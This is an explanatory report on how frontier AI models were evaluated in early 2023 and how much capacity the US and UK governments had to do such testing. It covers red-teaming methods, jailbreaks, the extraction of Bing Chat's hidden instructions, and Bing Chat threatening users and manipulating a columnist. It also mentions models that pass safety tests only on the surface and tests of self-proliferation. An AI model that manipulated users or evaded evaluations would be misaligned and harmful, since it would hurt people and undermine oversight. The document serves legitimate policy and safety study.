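# US and UK government capacity to evaluate frontier AI models in early 2023

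## What it took to evaluate a frontier model in early 2023

OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT are large language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and can therefore answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. People inside and outside government soon asked whether such a model could also help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Neither the US nor the UK government is publicly known to have had a team at the time whose job was to find out.

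A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. In early 2023 the term covered GPT-4 and a few close rivals. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) also required a frontier model to differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities, since researchers understand a novel model less well. The paper had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit institutes, and none listed a government body as an affiliation.

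An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a defined task and a way of scoring it. Researchers had long relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that produce a single score, according to *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023). A dangerous-capability evaluation more narrowly tests whether a model could give serious help with, or itself carry out, something severely harmful. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offense, manipulation, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation" (a model escaping the computers it runs on and acquiring new ones), and said that very few existing tests addressed harm on that scale.

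Red-teaming is less structured. People or programs try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer who gets a model to give instructions for making a poison has shown that the failure exists, but without a score usually cannot say how often it happens or whether the next model is worse.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In early 2023, Google DeepMind was working on a test of manipulation called "Make-me-say". It tests whether a language model, in conversation, can get a person who does not know about the game to say a word chosen in advance. Shevlane and colleagues described the test in one sentence, and a tester had to decide much more than that sentence covered to get a usable result.

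Testers first have to decide which risk deserves the effort, choosing manipulation over cyberattacks, for example. They also have to spell out who would exploit the ability and how. A fraudster might use it on thousands of pensioners, or a foreign service might use it to find a recruit. To design the tasks, testers pick words that range from easy to very hard, so that the test can still measure progress when a stronger model arrives, and decide how long a conversation may run. They also have to find participants and protect them, since the experiment involves manipulating people without telling them.

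The tester also needs access to the right version of the model. Companies train their public products to decline harmful requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what was asked.

A model that doesn't refuse a task may still underperform, so testers try to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They can reword the instructions, let the model write a private plan before each reply, or fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further on chosen examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance, so even careful tests before then underestimated its abilities.

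Each attempt is easy to score, because the person either says the word or does not, but a small sample leaves the success rate uncertain. If 20 of 50 people say it, the success rate is 40 percent, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 26 and 54 percent. With 500 people and the same rate, the range shrinks to between 36 and 44 percent, but the test costs ten times as much. The tester also has to know how often people say the word unprompted and how well a skilled human player does.

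Interpreting the results is the hardest part. A low score may mean that the model cannot manipulate people, that it declined to, or that the tester wrote poor prompts. A high score at a parlor game does not prove that the model could talk someone out of their savings. To judge danger from a score, the tester needs people who know how fraud or recruitment works in practice, and some idea beforehand of what result would be alarming.

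### Access, from queries to weights

The third step, getting access to the model, largely limits how good the other steps can be. Writers borrow three labels from software testing (black-box, grey-box and white-box access) but disagree about what each covers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and counts access to a version without safety training as black-box if the tester can only send it questions. For a government in early 2023, a simpler division is more useful. Query access means being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs, usually through a company's programming interface (API). Deep access means anything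 beyond that, such as fine-tuning, versions without safety training, the model's internal activations, or its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

Query access to the public product is the minimum a tester can have. It allows testers to run fixed question sets and write prompts by hand to try to provoke bad behavior. But it comes too late to affect the release, the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and the company's usage limits may keep the sample too small. Query access before release solves the timing problem. Access to a version without safety training largely solves the problem of hidden capabilities, because the tester can then distinguish tasks the model refuses from tasks it cannot do.

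Sampling can miss rare answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the company also discloses the probability that the model assigns to each successive word, the tester can multiply those probabilities to calculate the chance of that answer directly.

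Fine-tuning can expose abilities that no prompt brings out, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model could do if misused. Testers can use activations and gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, to search for failures automatically and study how the model arrives at an answer. Anyone who has the weights can do all of this on their own machines. This may matter more to a government than to an academic, because officials would hesitate to type secret knowledge about weapons into a company's website.

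Testers can use the training data to check whether the model had already seen the test questions, and the company's internal results to test what the company did not. Charnock and colleagues judge that outsiders with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repair failed ones.

Companies have reasons to limit access to their models. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture to a competitor, and a version without safety training is dangerous if it leaks. But a company can give auditors deep access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor runs any procedure on the model through an interface and cannot copy it. There was also precedent for giving officials special access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that OPT-175B, a large model that Meta released in 2022, had an access program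 open to researchers affiliated with governments.

A government that could only query GPT-4 could have found that it was able to do something dangerous, but could not have shown with any confidence that it was unable to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the necessary minimum for an audit, noting that they require no theory of the model's internals and show how the system would behave in use. Casper and colleagues argue that the space of possible inputs is too vast to cover, and that testers who only query have repeatedly missed jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and hidden backdoors. Independent testers had similarly limited access. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation.

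### Five inputs

Staff are the first input to an evaluation. Running the manipulation game requires people who can write the tasks, get the model's best performance and recognize a misleading result. In early 2023, that meant researchers with hands-on experience of large language models, working alongside specialists in the harm being tested.

Evaluating a frontier model requires an institution with the authority to choose which risk to test, spend money, run experiments on members of the public, and pass the result to an official who can act on it. The institution must also be able to keep secrets, because a method that gets dangerous help from a model is useful to criminals too.

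The third input is compute, and the amount a tester needs depends on access. Testers who send queries use the company's machines and can manage with a laptop and a budget, while those who hold the weights need processors. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, but OPT-175B has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fills more than four of the largest A100s, the Nvidia chip that most developers then used for training. Fine-tuning takes several times as much memory as loading the model.

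The fourth input is access to the model, which a company may offer, sell or give up under a legal demand. The fifth is methods, which are tasks, scoring rules and elicitation techniques that someone has already tried. A government with all five has in-house capacity, meaning it can run and interpret an evaluation itself. A government without them can still commission a study or read a company's report, but it has to rely largely on someone else's interpretation.

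The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a UK body that began work that June with a mandate from the Prime Minister, arrived at nearly the same list through practice. Its first progress report describes hiring researchers, securing promises of deep access, arranging compute through the data science team at 10 Downing Street and borrowing methods from outside organizations.

### From a proposal in 2021 to the Taskforce in 2023

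Governments had heard the case for building such capacity well before ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (August 2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the frontier model developer Anthropic, urged them to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems continuously and to do the core of that work in-house. They argued that in-house work would answer policymakers' own questions, reduce dependence on third parties and train officials to understand the technology. They predicted that if governments did nothing, AI products would take policymakers by surprise, hurried lawmaking would follow, and companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests.

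The surprise came, but the hurried lawmaking had not followed by June 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) later admitted the surprise, calling the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test what any customer could buy, and said in a footnote that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' systems. A government that had followed their advice exactly would have had staff and methods ready for GPT-4, but would not have had access to it before the public did.

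The main events ran as follows.

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: The UK government creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the same month researchers hold a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, which Shevlane and colleagues mention in their acknowledgments.
- March 8: A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives holds a hearing under the title "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?"
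- March 14: OpenAI releases GPT-4, which a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had tested beforehand.
- Late March: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- April: The UK government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce. Nitarshan Rajkumar interrupts his PhD to join DSIT.
- May 14: NBC broadcasts an interview on AI with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.
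- June: Ian Hogarth arrives as chair of the Taskforce. Its report of September 7 speaks of eleven weeks' work, which puts the start in the second half of June, about fourteen weeks after GPT-4.

### Schmidt's remark

In that interview Schmidt said of AI, "There's no one in the government who could get it right," according to Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* He was talking about regulation and wanted the leading companies to agree on limits among themselves, as Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023). His old company stood to gain from that. He also knew Washington well, having chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and had testified at the March hearing. A month before the broadcast he had told an interviewer, more mildly, that "very few people in government" understood the subject, according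 to Fortune (2023).

The Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report later quoted the stronger version as a summary of what the state could do at the frontier of AI. Read that way, it is a factual claim that can be checked against staff, institutions, compute, access and methods, and it may hold for only some of these. Even if the claim is true, Schmidt's conclusion does not follow, because a government short of experts can hire some. The report also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said instead that the public sector suffered from a "lack of will". If Altman was right, there should be evidence of inputs that a government could have obtained in early 2023 but did not.

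### Classified work

A check of this kind can only use what governments have made public, and there is reason to think some relevant work would stay secret. The UK government holds that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Governments are therefore least likely to announce the tests that matter most to them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention considerable efforts by military organizations to develop protocols for testing AI. Their September 2023 list of outside evaluators of frontier models contains no government body, but it covers only publicly known evaluators.

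The best-known figure from the period comes from Hogarth, who wrote that when he arrived, DSIT employed a single frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. His count covered only that department, which had roughly 1,500 civil servants, and left out the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. He was also writing a progress report, in which a low starting point makes the progress look greater. The director of GCHQ had joined the Taskforce's advisory board by September, which is evidence of interest but doesn't show whether her agency had tested a model in the spring.

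Governments can hide some inputs to an evaluation more easily than others. A large cluster of A100s tends to leave traces in budgets and contracts, and deep access to GPT-4 would have required OpenAI's cooperation. But a few analysts with ordinary accounts could have asked GPT-4 unclassified questions without leaving a trace.

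## How the leading developers tested their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of how they tested their models, so their testing is easier to reconstruct than any government's. The fullest account is the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023. Because the companies were describing their own products and chose their own examples, these accounts are better evidence of what the testers did than of how safe the models were.

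### GPT-4 from August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It says it spent six months before the launch on safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model, and that it had begun testing earlier versions before August. A government that first saw GPT-4 on release day was about seven months behind OpenAI.

OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts in August. More than 50 took part, with backgrounds that included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI later thanked 41 by name but did not list their employers, so the list doesn't show whether any worked for a government. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. The US and UK therefore had people able to do this work, though neither government had a team for it.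 OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favored risks that academics and AI firms were already worried about.

The experts tested several versions of the model, including GPT-4-early and forerunners of GPT-4-launch, the public version. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had few safeguards, while GPT-4-launch had further training to make it helpful and harmless. Because they had both kinds, the experts could often tell whether the model was refusing a request or unable to fulfill it. For example, when a tester asked about making a dangerous chemical from kitchen supplies, GPT-4-early gave the steps and GPT-4-launch apologized and declined. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on March 10, four days before the release, though they had already tested several similar versions.

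The experts put a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy, and the experts judged it most useful to people with no scientific training. But its answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that would have delayed a weapon-maker, especially when the expert asked for many steps. The experts could not get it to design a new biochemical substance.

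The comparison with search engines is the best-designed part of this work, because it measures what GPT-4 adds to the information anyone could already find. But OpenAI did not report how many questions the experts asked or how much time they saved on average, so outsiders can't tell how large the typical effect was.

The cybersecurity specialists whom OpenAI contracted found that GPT-4 could explain a flaw in a program if the code was short enough to fit in its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), but did poorly at writing an attack that used the flaw. It wrote realistic phishing emails when given background on the target.

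One tester connected GPT-4 to a web search, a chemistry database, a synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a leukemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that the tester could buy. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not say why. A single purchase is weak evidence of how often such a chain of steps would work.

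### What OpenAI measured and what it left out

OpenAI also built automated tests for hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with illegal acts. Staff sent the model prompts meant to draw out such content, then classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers labeled the replies. Because the tests were mostly automated, staff could repeat them on successive versions of the model and compare the results.

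OpenAI reported most of the results as improvements on GPT-3.5, the previous generation. GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often, and it followed company policy 29 percent more often when handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 sentence fragments, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. It also scored 19 percentage points higher on an internal test of avoiding false claims.

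The 82 percent figure is a reduction relative to GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had complied with 40 percent of forbidden requests, GPT-4 would still have complied with about 7 percent, so a user who kept trying could still get answers. These figures also measure only how often the model responded improperly, not how much a determined user could do with the answers. OpenAI relied on the experts' descriptions to assess that.

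OpenAI also used some of the experts' prompts to train the model. A copy of GPT-4 graded replies against a written rubric that separated, for example, a polite refusal from an evasive one, and OpenAI used the grades to guide the next round of training. Training on test prompts improves the product but can make the tests less reliable. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass an evaluation may behave well only on the surface, and suggest that testers keep some evaluations private. OpenAI wrote that the model retains a latent capacity for harmful output after safety training, and published examples of jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-4-launch.

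The GPT-4 System Card discloses several gaps in testing. It does not cover image inputs or custom fine-tuning. OpenAI had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from a US point of view. The Alignment Research Center, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. OpenAI held the weights and could have tested any version however it liked, so a lack of access can't explain the gaps in its own work.

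### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic used many testers with no known expertise. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), it recruited 324 people in the US through two websites for paid online work and asked them to make an AI assistant say harmful things. They made 38,961 attempts.

A worker chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching bad behavior and produced data for training safer models. Afterwards the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. On average, workers said they had succeeded about 35 percent of the time.

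Workers did not know which of 12 models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, with a single example to make it behave like a chatbot;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a version that wrote 16 replies and kept the two that an automatic rater judged least harmful;
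- a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer.

Random assignment makes this a controlled experiment, unlike OpenAI's expert testing. The 14 examples made almost no difference, although the same researchers had earlier found them effective on fixed test prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than live attackers. Keeping the least harmful of 16 replies worked best, but largely because those models avoided answering.

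The best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other types of model. That trend comes from the automatic rater's scores, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well with the same kind of rater. The workers' ratings show no clear trend with size. RLHF may well have made the larger models safer, but the experiment is weaker evidence of this than the best-known result suggests.

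People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the five-point scale, the reviewers and the original attacker reached only 0.32. When the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure and counted only the reviewers, kappa rose to 0.55. If reviewers had called half the attacks successful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two of them agreed about 78 percent of the time. A government that wanted to ban or delay a model based on such ratings would have had trouble defending them.

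The study also provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities. The most common attacks concerned discrimination, hate speech and violence. The researchers saw no requests for malicious code, though the models' training data included computer programs. About 50 people produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and a few reused a template to earn money faster. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers could judge the answers. OpenAI's experts could judge such answers, but their tests had no random assignment, and OpenAI published no success rates. Neither company had publicly combined the two methods when GPT-4 came out.

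In December 2022 a team led by Ethan Perez at Anthropic published evaluations that language models had written. OpenAI cites this work for the finding that sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, can get worse as models get larger. Shevlane and colleagues consider automated test-writing a promising way to cover more situations. But they point out that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down does not show how it would act if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

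### Google DeepMind's proposal and earlier work at Meta

Google and Meta had also tried to provoke harmful output from their own chatbots, but they tested smaller models or looked for milder harms. Researchers at Meta had paid crowdworkers to elicit offensive replies from three chatbots, the largest with 2.7 billion weights, and released about 5,000 of the conversations. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built on that collection in early 2022 and used one language model to attack another. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the automated attacks led the target model to describe groups of people offensively and to leak private training data. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models in February 2023, it reported results on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, none of which tests whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

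The May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues is more ambitious, but it proposes a "blueprint" rather than describing what Google DeepMind was already doing. Under the blueprint, a developer would test smaller models before starting a large training run, use the results to forecast what the large model might do, and test again at regular intervals during training. The developer could delay or pause the run if the results were worrying. Before release, outside researchers and independent auditors would examine the model. The developer would then release it gradually and test it again after each significant update.

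"Model evaluation for extreme risks" consists mostly of recommendations. Its section on existing work names only a few tests for extreme risks: the Alignment Research Center's work on self-proliferation, experts' tests of GPT-4 on cybersecurity and chemical purchases, and Google DeepMind's manipulation game. These relate to about four of the nine dangerous abilities it lists. In March, OpenAI had also called for more research on evaluating persuasion, long-term planning and situational awareness (such as whether a model can tell that someone is testing it). The leading developers were asking for some of the same tests that a government would have needed.

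The paper makes a strong case that developers would stay ahead of outsiders in some respects. Shevlane and colleagues argue that internal evaluation is irreplaceable because a company's researchers know how the model was developed and have deeper access than an API allows. They also describe the supply of outside auditors as underdeveloped. The argument favors the developers that employed much of the group, but the paper also recommends that policymakers require external audits of highly capable models.

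### How many people did the work

None of these companies is known to have published how many employees tested models in early 2023, but their credits and author lists allow a rough estimate. In the table, the number of people comes from those lists. The staff totals are round assumptions, so the shares are inferences.

| Developer | Role in published work | People | Assumed staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
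| OpenAI | Credited with GPT-4's safety and policy evaluations | 24 | 400 | 6% |
| OpenAI | Credited as in-house adversarial testers of GPT-4 | 62 | 400 | about 15% |
| Anthropic | Core contributors to the study by Ganguli and colleagues | 11 | 100 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | Authors of the paper by Shevlane and colleagues | 10 | more than 1,000 | under 1% |

The two OpenAI groups overlap. Many of the 62 testers also appear in the credits for engineering, security or legal work, so they probably spent only a small part of their time attacking the model. The Anthropic team included people who mainly trained models, and the Google DeepMind staff credited on a policy paper were not necessarily full-time testers. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI had between 10 and 30 people whose main job was evaluating risks, Anthropic had about as many or fewer, and Google DeepMind had fewer than 10 working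 specifically on dangerous capabilities.

There is no comparable list to count from for Microsoft, Meta or the rest of Google. Microsoft had more than 200,000 employees, so even a team of 100 would have been less than 0.05 percent of its staff.

These are small numbers for companies whose products were reaching millions of people, and a government department could have afforded to employ as many testers. But OpenAI's testers could also ask the engineers who had built the model why it behaved as it did, and get a modified version to try next. A government team of the same size could not have done this without the company's help.

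OpenAI appears to have had much less in-house expertise on weapons. Its credits for GPT-4 list one employee for red-teaming on non-proliferation and national security, and the company relied on outside experts for much of the specialist knowledge. Using outside experts is a sensible way to get advice quickly, but the company loses their knowledge when they leave, and if it cannot judge an answer about nerve agents itself, it has to trust their judgment. Governments employ their own weapons scientists, so this may be one area where the developers were behind them.

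### Bing Chat

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat, an assistant built into its search engine, to a limited group of users. Microsoft confirmed on March 14 that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Members of the public had therefore been using a form of the model for five weeks before OpenAI released it, while OpenAI was still finishing its safety work.

Within days, users had tricked Bing Chat into revealing its hidden instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. The chatbot insulted some users and threatened others. In a two-hour conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and on February 17 it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day.

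Anyone could discover this fault without special knowledge by continuing to talk to the model. It was not a dangerous capability in the sense of help with a weapon. Ganguli and colleagues had asked their workers for four turns, and most of the conversations ran from one to four, so a repeat of Anthropic's study could easily have missed a fault that appeared much later in a conversation. Testers can fix that by allowing longer conversations, but only if they think of it beforehand.

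The episode shows that Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, could work closely with OpenAI and still release a frontier model without catching behavior that users found within days. A government team would probably have missed some of that behavior too. The episode does not show that OpenAI's months of testing were useless. Microsoft had customized the model for search, and the public evidence doesn't settle how much of the fault lay in those changes, in the early version of GPT-4 or in Microsoft's own checks.

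### Results without published thresholds

Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb for interpreting results was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions. The rule is cautious, but it sets no test score at which a company would have to stop.

OpenAI had not published such a score when it released GPT-4. The weapons experts found that the model could save hours of research, and OpenAI responded by training it to refuse more of these requests. It did not say what finding would have led it to cancel the launch. OpenAI had also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers. They expected another six months' delay to reduce that effect. OpenAI reported the forecast but did not explain how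 much weight it gave this prediction when deciding to release the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities until later in the year. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, linking capability levels to the safeguards it promised to have in place. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October and published a first version of the team's framework, with risk levels and rules for release, in December. The companies may have had private limits in the spring, but outsiders could not check test results against them.

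### How far ahead the developers were

The developers' lead over governments was smaller in testing methods than in staff or access to models. OpenAI mainly had experts use the model and write down what they found. The more systematic tests were partly public. RealToxicityPrompts was free to use, and OpenAI released OpenAI Evals, its software for running benchmarks, along with GPT-4. Ganguli and colleagues published their instructions to workers, their statistical methods and all 38,961 attacks.

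Their study was also cheap by government standards. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At those rates, pay for the whole collection would have totaled about $58,000 to $74,000, excluding website fees, computing and the researchers' salaries. A department could have run a similar study on Meta's OPT-175B in late 2022 if it had joined the access program, found the processors to run the model and hired a few people who knew how to use it.

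The published record may understate the developers' lead. Ganguli and colleagues note that organizations have strong reasons to keep red-teaming results private, since these can embarrass a company or reveal how its systems work. Testers also learn through months of failed attempts which prompts and settings draw out a model's abilities, and they publish little of this knowledge. A government that had copied every published method would still have had to learn this for itself, and it could have practiced on GPT-4-early only with OpenAI's agreement.

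## Machine learning staff in the US and UK civil services

To use the developers' published methods, a government needed people who had worked with large language models. In early 2023, neither the US nor the UK government could say how many it employed, because both counted staff by official job category and the categories did not separate the few people with this experience from other staff.

### Data analysts, engineers and model testers

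A data analyst looks for patterns in existing records, such as tax returns, sometimes with a simple predictive model. A machine learning engineer builds and maintains systems that learn from data, such as a program that spots vehicles in drone photographs. Someone who has trained or tested large language models has narrower experience. They know how to fine-tune a model, how much rewording a prompt can change its answers, and how to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because the task was badly posed.

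A data analyst could work out that 20 successes in 50 attempts at Google DeepMind's manipulation game leave a wide margin of error, and an engineer could write the software that runs the conversations and stores the results. But neither would necessarily know whether a better prompt would have raised the number of successes to 35.

A good engineer could probably learn to test language models within months, so even a count of machine learning engineers would have shown a government how many people it could retrain. But when the Frontier AI Taskforce advertised for a senior research engineer in the autumn of 2023, it asked for someone who already had excellent knowledge of training, fine-tuning, prompting or evaluating current models, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*.

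### The missing US headcount

US federal agencies classify most jobs by occupational series, a numbered category such as mathematics, computer science or IT management. Someone who trained language models could be in any of these, along with colleagues who had never used one. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, therefore could not find these specialists by searching job categories.

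Congress had ordered a count. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OPM had to do four things:

- identify the skills that AI staff need;
- create an occupational series for AI work or update an existing one;
- estimate how many AI staff each agency employed;
- forecast how many each agency would need in two and five years.

The new series and the estimate were due in July 2022. OPM published its list of skills a year later, and ITIF's *The Federal Government Is Falling Behind on AI Skills* (2023) listed the other three tasks as not done that September. In December the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that OPM had given it no documents showing that the estimate existed. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported that OPM said in February 2024 that it had finished the work.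 GAO accepted this by May 2024, a year too late to help anyone assemble a testing team when GPT-4 came out.

OPM refused to create a single AI job series and told GAO that one would not suit the needs of individual agencies. The objection is reasonable, because a meteorologist who uses machine learning to predict storms still needs to know meteorology, and a separate AI category could cut that job off from the rest of the profession. But OPM could have counted AI staff by the work they did without giving them a new job category.

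The test OPM later adopted would not have identified the staff who could evaluate frontier models either. In *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, Hinton (2024) told agencies to treat a job as AI work if it fitted OPM's definition of AI, regularly took up at least 25 percent of the employee's time, and required higher-level AI skills at the point of hiring. Suppose an agency hired 41 people for their AI skills, of whom 40 spend a quarter of the week maintaining fraud-detection models and one has fine-tuned a large language model. The agency would count all 41 as AI staff, even though only one could test GPT-4.

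The Department of Defense had the same difficulty, despite having spent billions of dollars on AI. GAO found in a separate report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills (GAO, 2023). Defense officials replied that the auditors had confused work roles with occupational series, according to DefenseScoop. A work role describes what a person does, so the department could use it to identify model testers where an occupational series would not distinguish them. But the department had not finished identifying its AI staff by any method.

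Agencies also disagreed about what counted as AI. Twenty of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in total, about 200 of which were in operation. Fifteen of the 20 lists were incomplete or inaccurate, and two included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI. Agencies that cannot identify their AI projects will also struggle to identify the staff who work on them.

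### How agencies carried out earlier AI laws

OPM was not unusually slow. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho 2023) is a Stanford study of how well the government had carried out the AI in Government Act and two executive orders on AI from 2019 and 2020. The researchers released their results in December 2022 and a conference version in August 2023. They could confirm that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements. Their detailed count puts the confirmed share at about a quarter, with seven requirements missed and 26 unclear.

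The 26 unclear cases call for caution because the researchers relied on public documents, and agencies may have done some of the work without announcing it. The missed deadlines are better evidence. The government met none of the Act's four dated requirements on time, two of which were for OPM, one for the White House budget office and one for agencies generally.

Expertise varied a great deal between US agencies. One of the executive orders required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for overseeing AI. Lawrence and colleagues looked for plans from 41 agencies and found five. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws it could use to regulate AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take. It had already written a strategy for AI in health care, so it had people who could answer the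 questions.

None of these laws directed agencies to test frontier models. They dealt mostly with research funding, the government's own use of AI and the regulation of particular applications. Even full compliance would not have created a team of testers, though it would have produced better information about staff.

### Where new AI PhDs went

Surveys of graduates suggest that few AI researchers entered government. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) reports that 65.4 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2021, 28.2 percent into academia and 0.7 percent into government. The underlying counts are 195 people in industry, 84 in academia and, by subtraction, two in government. The same arithmetic gives about 20 people entering government from 2016 through 2021.

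These figures cover first jobs only, so they miss researchers who joined an agency later and people who learned the work without a PhD in AI, as many engineers at the developers had. Someone with a new PhD in AI might also have studied robot navigation and never trained a language model. The figures are therefore better evidence of how rarely researchers considered a government career than of how many testers a government had.

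Nationality explains part of the shortfall. About 69 percent of new computer science PhDs in North America in 2021 were international students, and US agencies can generally hire only citizens and nationals into the main civil service. If the same share applied to AI PhDs, fewer than 100 of that year's roughly 300 graduates were eligible. The UK's looser rules allowed Commonwealth citizens and many Europeans to apply for most posts.

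The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, told Congress about the shortage in March 2021, two years before GPT-4. It called the lack of talent in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies the greatest obstacle to being ready for AI by 2025. The commission proposed an academy to train digital specialists for government and a civilian reserve of technologists who would serve part-time. It mainly wanted people to buy, build and use AI, but many of them could have learned to test it.

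### Digital staff in the UK

The UK government had better statistics than the US, but they covered a much broader group, digital professionals. About 4 percent of civil servants were digital professionals, compared with an industry average of 8 to 12 percent, according to an estimate by the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) in the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). The civil service had about 520,000 staff, so 4 percent is roughly 21,000 people.

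That group included people who designed web forms, maintained old payment systems and managed software projects. If one in 100 had been a machine learning engineer, the government would have had about 200 of them, compared with about 20 if the figure had been one in 1,000. The published totals don't show which is closer, and neither number measures experience with large language models. DSIT's single frontier AI researcher would not have been identifiable in such a total.

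Departments were also struggling to hire digital staff of any kind. About 37 percent of their digital recruitment campaigns failed. Vacancies rose from about 3,900 in April 2022 to 4,100 in October, which would mean about one in six digital posts was empty. CDDO hoped to cut the vacancy rate to below 10 percent by 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of digital apprentices fell from 800 to 637, so departments were not making up the shortfall by training beginners.

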